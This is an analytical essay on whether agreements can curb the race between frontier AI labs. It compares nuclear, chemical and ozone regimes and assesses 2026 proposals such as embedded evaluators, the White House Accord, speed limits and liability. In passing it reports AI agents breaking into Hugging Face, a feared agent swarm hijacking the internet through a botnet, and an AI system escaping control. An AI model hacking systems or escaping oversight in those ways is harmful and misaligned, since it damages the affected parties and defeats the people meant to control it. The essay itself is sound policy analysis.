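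INPO inspects plants, gives their operators report cards and spreads good practice. It relies mainly on peer pressure but can also take stronger measures. It twice showed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, citing Rees, adds that INPO got one company's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

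After the accident, the regulator also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). It can revoke a plant's licence, and the threat of stricter rules gives companies a reason to keep their own system working.

Insurance gave the companies another reason to cooperate. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the companies own together. The insurer also uses INPO's inspections to set its prices, so a company with a poor report may pay more.

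But insurance had not been enough before the accident at Three Mile Island. The plants were already covered for harm to the public, and since 1975 the law had required every operator to help pay for the largest accidents at other plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* points out that the companies began policing one another only after the accident, when they also began paying premiums to their joint insurer in advance, and argues from this that insurers owned by their customers are better at solving collective-action problems. This is plausible, but the accident itself could explain the change. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, also works for an AI insurance company.

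Companies with a shared reputation can protect it by hiding problems as well as by fixing them. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal poor practices at both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. An industry's own inspectors may face the same pressure to hide problems, which is one reason to have a government regulator as well.

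Nuclear safety has improved since the 1980s. A national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, found far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents, and gave INPO part of the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry lobby NEI, also credits a strong regulator, the companies' safety culture and a greater focus on the most serious risks. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more weight to protesters and to the enforcement that followed the accident. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, so INPO's record is evidence for peer inspection backed by a regulator but is little evidence for peer inspection alone.

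### A code without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public already distrusted chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme's six codes covered more than 100 management practices, including preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

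The codes listed what companies had to manage but set no required level of improvement. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

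*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used the reports that American factories must send to the federal government about the toxic chemicals they release. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

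King and Lenox weighted chemicals by how poisonous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Companies with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to be members, which does not in itself count against them, since they had the most to learn. But from 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis but not when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That second test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990 to detect any effect.

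Total emissions showed a similar pattern. After 1989, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that membership had not caused.

The study is good evidence that the code did not make members clean up faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Members might have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme could also have reduced accidents, which the study did not measure, or encouraged non-members to improve. The statistical models explained only a small part of the differences between companies.

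King and Lenox suggest that joining helped some poor performers hide their record, because outsiders could not easily tell which companies followed the code and which had only signed it. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had also found collective-action problems in the programme. King and Lenox add that the companies were protecting their reputation more directly than clean air or water. A fisherman who overfishes eventually catches less, but a chemical company can keep polluting if its trade association improves its image.

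In 2002 the industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, summarises King's later research, which found that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups and often on outside checks.

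### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom looked for what successful groups had in common when they shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She first hoped to find particular rules that worked everywhere, but her team found 112 kinds of rule about where, when and how much people could harvest, and success did not depend on any one of them. She then looked for more general features of long-lasting systems, which she called design principles.

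*Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* gives an updated list of Ostrom's principles. The table applies them to the ozone treaty, INPO and Responsible Care in its first decade. These judgements are rough, because Ostrom developed the principles mainly for local resources.

| Design principle | Ozone treaty | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | Yes | Yes | Partly |
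| Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Most people affected can help make the rules | Governments can | Companies can | Companies can |
| Accountable monitors check both users and the resource | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Penalties start low and rise with repeated violations | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
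| The government accepts the users' right to make rules | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Larger systems have several layers of organisation | Yes | Yes | Weakly |

Responsible Care differs most from the others in monitoring and penalties. Its members met often to discuss problems, but no one independent checked what they did afterwards. Antitrust law also limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another. INPO largely avoided this problem because the regulator and the insurer could act on what its inspectors found.

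All three arrangements leave some of the people who bear the risk without a say in the rules. Ostrom's villagers usually made the rules for a resource they depended on, but people living near a nuclear or chemical plant do not vote on the industry's rules, though they would suffer in an accident. The public is in the same position when AI labs set their own limits.

Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of Ostrom's principles. Two-thirds confirmed that lasting systems followed most of the principles and failed ones did not. That is good support for the list as a whole, but it does not show that a group will succeed by copying it.

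Ostrom's own experiments are better evidence of what causes cooperation. Groups of eight people could put tokens into a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. They would have earned the most by putting in 36 tokens between them, but standard theory predicted 64, and at first they put in even more. Talking face to face raised their earnings considerably, although nobody could enforce a promise. When they could fine one another without talking first, the cost of the fines used up much of the gain. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum.

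A weakly enforced outside rule can limit overuse of a shared resource less than letting people talk to one another. In an experiment in Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues told some villagers to limit the time they spent harvesting from a simulated forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. These villagers harvested more than others who had no rule but could talk among themselves. Antitrust law makes such conversations risky for AI labs.

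### How frontier AI compares

AI researchers often look to nuclear power for ideas. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that work on domestic safety regulation was quite optimistic about adapting the nuclear industry's methods. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the closest parallel among the industries it examines. It uses civilian power stations as the comparison because it accepts that nuclear weapons are a poor one, partly because they face clear physical limits that AI does not. This only partly answers the objection, since power stations also face physical limits and can't be copied as digital files the way AI models can.

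| | Ozone treaty | Nuclear power | Chemical industry | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nearly every country | Few companies | About 1,500 companies | About a dozen labs |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes, by testing the air | Yes, with inspectors on site | Partly, from public pollution data | They can see large data centres but not what they train |
| Prize for breaking ranks | Small for most | Small | Lower costs | Possibly enormous |
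| Substitutes | Other chemicals | Safer operation of the same plants | Cleaner processes | Weaker models for some uses |
| Does an accident teach before it destroys? | Damage built up gradually | Yes | Yes, but at a terrible cost | Small accidents can, but the worst might not |

Frontier AI is most like nuclear power in its number of actors. Both industries have only a few leading companies, which can watch one another and each have a large stake in the industry's reputation. But American nuclear companies all answered to one regulator, which decided who could run a reactor. No regulator covers both American and Chinese AI labs, and cheaper training methods could let in newcomers. The ozone treaty suggests that even many actors can cooperate if members can put those outside at a disadvantage. In the chemical industry, by contrast, more than nine in ten companies stayed out of the programme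 in 1990.

**Visibility.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI is tangible enough to monitor. It estimates that if current trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. Inspectors could visit such a site as they visit a reactor. But they have no test that would reveal a secret model wherever in the world it is, as air samples can reveal banned CFCs.

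The AI labs' safety frameworks resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO, because labs mostly judge their own progress. King and Lenox could check whether chemical companies kept their promises because the law required every large plant to report its emissions. Without comparable figures from AI labs, it may be hard to tell a careful lab from one that only looks careful.

AI differs most from the other fields in how much a rival could gain by refusing to cooperate. A country that went on making CFCs could sell them, but in a shrinking market. A nuclear company that neglected safety might save some money, but regulation limited competition, so it could not easily take its rivals' customers. A chemical company could gain more by cutting costs, but it could hardly gain the lead over its whole industry that an AI lab might hope for.

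In the ozone example, once every other country has joined, the trade ban works as long as joining costs less than 8, but it would fail if staying out offered an extra prize of 20. In Gan's race model, a lab's expected payoff was 2.24 if it broke a common rule and 1.59 if it followed the rule. To make cheating unprofitable, the expected penalty would have to exceed the difference of 0.65, which is nearly two-thirds of the value of the lab's ordinary business. A slightly higher insurance premium or disapproval from other chief executives would be a far smaller penalty.

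**Substitutes.** A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, and a well-run reactor still produces electricity. Chemical companies can sometimes make the same product with a cleaner process, which may save them money on wasted materials. Weaker AI models are good enough for many tasks, but they do not replace a model whose main attraction is doing what others can't. The abilities that make such a model dangerous may be the same ones customers want.

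Safer methods of building capable models would make AI more like the ozone case. Governments could encourage their development by promising to require every lab to use any method that proved effective and affordable. A company that invented such a method could then expect all its rivals to need it. It would also lose less by adopting the method early, because its competitors would soon bear the same cost.

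The break-ins of summer 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their monitoring, so AI companies can learn from accidents before a catastrophe. But accidents alone may not keep companies focused on safety. Nuclear companies stayed focused for decades with the help of a regulator and an insurer, while chemical companies responded to the Bhopal disaster with a code that nobody enforced. Governments were able to tighten the ozone treaty several times because the ozone layer thinned slowly, but AI developers might not get a second attempt if a system escaped and they could not recover it.

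## Do the current proposals and agreements change the incentives?

In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, shipping early scored one point more than testing, whatever the rival did. An agreement can remove that advantage by making speed less rewarding or by punishing it. It can also leave the advantage in place and ask labs to behave better while they race, for instance by monitoring their models more closely. Closer monitoring may well prevent accidents, but it doesn't reduce what a lab gains from getting ahead.

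One test of the 2026 arrangements is therefore whether they change what a lab gains by going faster than its rivals. Information can also help if the labs are in an assurance game, where each already prefers to hold back if the others do and may only need good evidence that the others are holding back.

### A letter asking for brakes

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the world to be able to slow down if it had to, but did not ask for a pause. They thought competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

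They disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

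The letter does not change what a lab gains from speed. A signatory's company could have doubled its pace the next day without breaking any promise. But John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps to establish common knowledge, meaning that people know something and also know that the others know it. In the assurance game, a lab tests its models only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. That confidence should rise when the rival's chief scientist publicly worries about the race.

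The signatures probably don't raise the chance of a slowdown by much. People who agree on wanting a way to slow AI development may disagree about when to use it, and Sawyer's signature is weak evidence that Google would slow down. Most signatories also don't decide how fast their companies develop AI.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

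Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. They can learn a lot from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | Would it change the gain from speed? |
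|---|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded in every frontier lab | Each lab | No, but it could help labs check that rivals keep to a limit |
| Common standards and limits on the pace of progress | Labs in democratic countries, with government support | Yes, if someone enforces the limits |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Yes, if each side can check the other |

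Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators, the step that does not reduce the reward for speed. That is understandable, since agreeing on a limit with competitors could break antitrust law. Because laws take time, Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk also supported the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but a lab could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the acceleration that worries Amodei.

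Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because his company is winning the race. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times raised a similar objection about countries, describing the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Both objections are about who would benefit from a limit, and neither shows that the labs could slow down without one.

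### Evaluators inside the labs

By 15 October, six employees of METR had desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content.

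Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity group SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, apart from redactions |
| Third, so far METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

These terms followed a dispute in which, Reuters reported, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The labs also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators must hold no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Those conditions help, but if an evaluator criticises one lab harshly, other labs may still not invite it in.

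Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks get teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have them there. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the labs have not delivered all the access they promised because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

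Even a perfect evaluator would not reduce the reward for winning the race. The hope is that evaluators could shorten the time a lab can hide its progress, making rivals more willing to hold back. For now, evaluators have no shared limit on the pace of development to check. Clubic reports that Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and those are the details a rival would most want before slowing down. An agreement could get around this by having evaluators at each lab publish one line a month stating whether the lab had kept to the agreed limit, and keep everything else confidential.

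### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team will make sure this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it, and an independent committee of the company's board will oversee the results. The companies will also meet to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, including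 its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

No court can enforce the Accord and it contains no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves.

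On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on some dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aimed to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

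The Accord's deadlines make compliance easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But a lab could meet every deadline while doubling its pace of AI development.

Gan applied a model of three racing labs to the Accord and found that the Accord would not slow them. Each lab can still decide how much computing power to devote to capabilities, so it still chooses 50 per cent. Audits could lower the risk by leading to more or better safety work, but the labs would offset part of the improvement by speeding up. If audits made safety research a quarter more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In the model, however, the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capabilities to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. If audits instead led the labs to double the share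 they use for safety from 5 to 10 per cent, they would use 59 per cent for capabilities and the risk would be 67.5 per cent. Making the four layers compulsory by law would not change this, because each lab would still set its own pace.

Gan's model may exaggerate how much the labs would speed up, because its labs earn nothing from serving customers. When a quarter of their computing power is reserved for safety, they leave none for customers. A real lab that did this would lose its income. Gan also does not model how well auditors do their work. An auditor might find a fault so serious that a lab would delay a release, even though the Accord does not require a delay.

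These weaknesses affect the size of the result more than its direction. Even without a model, it is clear that an agreement with no penalties and no limit on pace doesn't change the reward for speed. The Accord may still prevent some accidents, and a lab that skipped monitoring to save money would now have to explain why it broke a public promise.

### A standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, which could give the auditors a common test. Its effect on the labs' incentives would depend on what happened to a lab that failed or refused the test. If nothing happened, the standards would resemble the chemical industry's early safety code, which had no penalties for companies that violated it.

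Suppose a lab sells $6 billion of AI services a year, and skipping the certification test, which delays a model by three months, would earn it an extra $1 billion. If a quarter of its customers would refuse an uncertified model, skipping the test would lose the lab $1.5 billion in sales, so it would make more money by testing. If only a tenth would refuse, the lab would lose $600 million, which is less than it would gain, so it would skip the test. A government could make up for the missing demand for certified models by buying only those models, or by banning the sale of any others.

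The labs would have expertise, and perhaps money, that the body needed, so they might persuade it to write an easy test. A hard test could also measure the wrong thing. If it covered only how well a chatbot refused dangerous requests, labs would compete on refusals and race as before on everything else.

### A speed limit in law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law that would require frontier companies to accept risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can build its own successors and pace frontier development as a whole.

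The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day version on itself, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

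Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build its next model with help from its old model, but only 60 with help from its new one. During the waiting period, the lab works at the slower speed.

| Waiting period | Time to build the next model |
|---|---|
| None | 60 days |
| 14 days | 67 days |
| 60 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 105 days |

In this example, Anthropic's rule sets it back a week per model. A lab that adopted a 90-day wait alone would lose 45 days per model and be six months behind after four models. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so no lab is likely to adopt such a wait alone voluntarily. If a law made every lab wait, none would fall behind the others.

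However, the waiting period would not make winning less valuable. In Gan's model, only the gaps between the labs' arrival dates affect who wins, so an equal delay for every lab does not change the contest. Each lab would still gain by cheating, and the government would have to catch those that did. The exception for safety work would be an obvious way to cheat, because research into why a model makes mistakes can also make it more capable.

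Amodei's last principle might do more to change the incentives. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A lab that wanted to get ahead would have to improve its safety first, so competition between labs would reward safety work. Amodei did not propose specific thresholds.

A lab would gain just as much from looking safe as from being safe. Thezvi worries that companies could easily game the risk reports, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for complying with California's law and another that it treats as the real one. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

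No such law exists, and the labs have kept competing. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (Actualno.com, 2026) says that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, and that both it and OpenAI say they mean to slow down rather than stop. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has since paused further releases, and that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

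### Making labs pay for harm

Liability changes the incentive directly by making a lab pay for harm to other people. Suppose releasing a model three months early would earn a lab $2 billion but add 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that costs outsiders $50 billion. The expected harm is $2.5 billion, which is more than the lab would gain. The lab would still release early if it bore none of that harm, but would wait if it expected to pay for all of it.

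But a company can't pay more than it has. If the lab would go bankrupt after paying $30 billion, its expected bill is only $1.5 billion, and it releases the model early. The larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the damage the lab can pay for, and it would pay nothing after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

A lab's incentives also depend on the rule for deciding who pays for harm. Amodei wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and does not think that obeying an AI law should protect them from being sued. If a court accepts thorough testing as reasonable care, a lab that tested thoroughly would owe nothing for an accident, even if its haste had made the accident more likely. This kind of liability encourages testing but may not discourage speed, unless courts treat haste itself as careless. Under strict liability, a lab pays for the harm it causes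 however careful it was, so it has a reason both to take care and to slow down.

**Insurance** could partly solve the bankruptcy problem. If a law required the lab to buy insurance for the full $50 billion, an insurer that understood the risk would charge $2.5 billion more for an early release, and the lab would wait. But nobody has good data on AI disasters, so insurers might refuse to cover them, or set premiums too low to win business from one another. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of companies at once, which might bankrupt the insurer too.

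The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts instead award extra damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of an uninsurable one. If an accident did $100 million of damage but had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a $50 billion disaster, the court would add $500 million to the damages. The lab would then pay for some of the larger risk while it still could. Someone would have to estimate the probability of the larger disaster, and the lab's lawyers would certainly dispute the estimate.

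Both Amodei and thezvi think liability is necessary but not sufficient. That seems right for the worst risks. But liability could provide much of the incentive to prevent a break-in at another company, where the victim survives and can identify the culprit.

### Sharing the prize

A lab has less reason to race if losing is nearly as good as winning. The Windfall Clause, under which labs pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes, reduces the incentive to race only if the losing labs care about those causes.

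Sharing with the losers would have a stronger effect than donating the same amount to others. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is half of the industry's total value, and the existing businesses of three labs make up the other half in equal shares.

| What the winner does with the prize | Part of the labs' combined value still at stake in the race |
|---|---|
| Keeps it all | 50% |
| Donates half to good causes | 33% |
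| Divides half equally among the three labs, including itself | 25% |

Cutting the stake to 25 per cent slows Gan's labs as much as making the contest half as decisive does, and the chance of catastrophe again falls to 49 per cent. Of the voluntary arrangements here, this one most directly reduces the gain from speed. But competitors could not safely agree to it without legal advice, since firms that share their profits have little reason to compete on price.

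Even without openly breaking its promise, a winner could avoid paying by reinvesting its income so that it reported little profit. Shareholders would probably resist the clause from the start. Karpf notes that Anthropic has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion to investors, and people who bought shares hoping for a large part of that will not be keen to give half of it away. There are also reasons to win besides money. A lab leader who believes that only his own company can build AI safely would want to win even if he had to give away every dollar.

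### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge binds a lab only once enough of its rivals have signed, which addresses the fear of being the only one to slow down. In Gan's main scenario, a lab expects a payoff of 0.48 if all three labs race, 0.38 if it alone holds back and 1.59 if all three hold back. An unconditional promise could therefore lower its payoff by 0.10. If the promise takes effect only when all three have signed, the lab gets 0.48 if the others refuse and 1.59 if they agree, so signing can't lower its payoff and may raise it by 1.11.

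Environmental treaties work similarly. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered, had ratified it.

The labs would have to choose how many signatures are needed for the pledge to take effect. If it requires everyone, a single lab can block it. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 80 per cent chance of signing. The chance that all five sign is 33 per cent, while the chance that at least four do is 74 per cent. But if only four sign, the fifth lab is free to keep racing while the others hold back, and each of the four would prefer to be the lab that didn't sign.

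A conditional pledge helps labs start holding back but doesn't make them continue. Once all three of Gan's labs have slowed, each would still gain by speeding up again. The pledge therefore needs a way to detect hidden progress, which embedded evaluators could provide, and a penalty for cheating. Each lab could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it broke the limit, although in this example the deposit would have to be worth about two-thirds of a lab's ordinary business.

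None of the labs' existing promises quite fits this description. Anthropic's policy ties some of its delays to what competitors do, but its competitors have not signed anything that would take effect at the same time. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators comes closer, and suggests that labs will copy each other's commitments when doing so doesn't make them fall behind.

### What would slowing down cost?

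One objection to all these proposals is that a slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. For the delay to save as many lives as it loses on average, it would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by 0.075 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million, the delay would have to lower its chance by 6 percentage points. People who fear extinction can therefore accept a year's delay for a very small reduction in risk, while people who expect smaller disasters should want much better evidence that the delay would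 help.

How much people lose under a rule also depends on what it restricts. Amodei's waiting period would stop a new model from working on its successors but would still let medical researchers use it in the meantime. They would lose something later, because the next model would be delayed.

The other objection is that careful developers would lose the lead to careless ones. A rule that binds every lab largely answers this within one country, but a voluntary promise does not. The objection is harder to answer between countries. Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but he estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If only American labs took an extra year, they could lose their whole lead.

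He wants to slow China by other means, including tighter limits on its access to chips, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of someone else's. Thezvi thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would advance the frontier much by itself after catching up. If Chinese labs advance partly by copying American models, a slower American frontier would slow them too. If they don't, an American slowdown of a year or two would need China's agreement, and talks between the two governments have so far produced no commitment on pace.

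Some critics think pacing is far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Thezvi would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the obstacle to stopping is a collective-action problem that better agreements could overcome. If not, he and his critics disagree about the danger itself, and conditional pledges or inspections would not resolve that disagreement.
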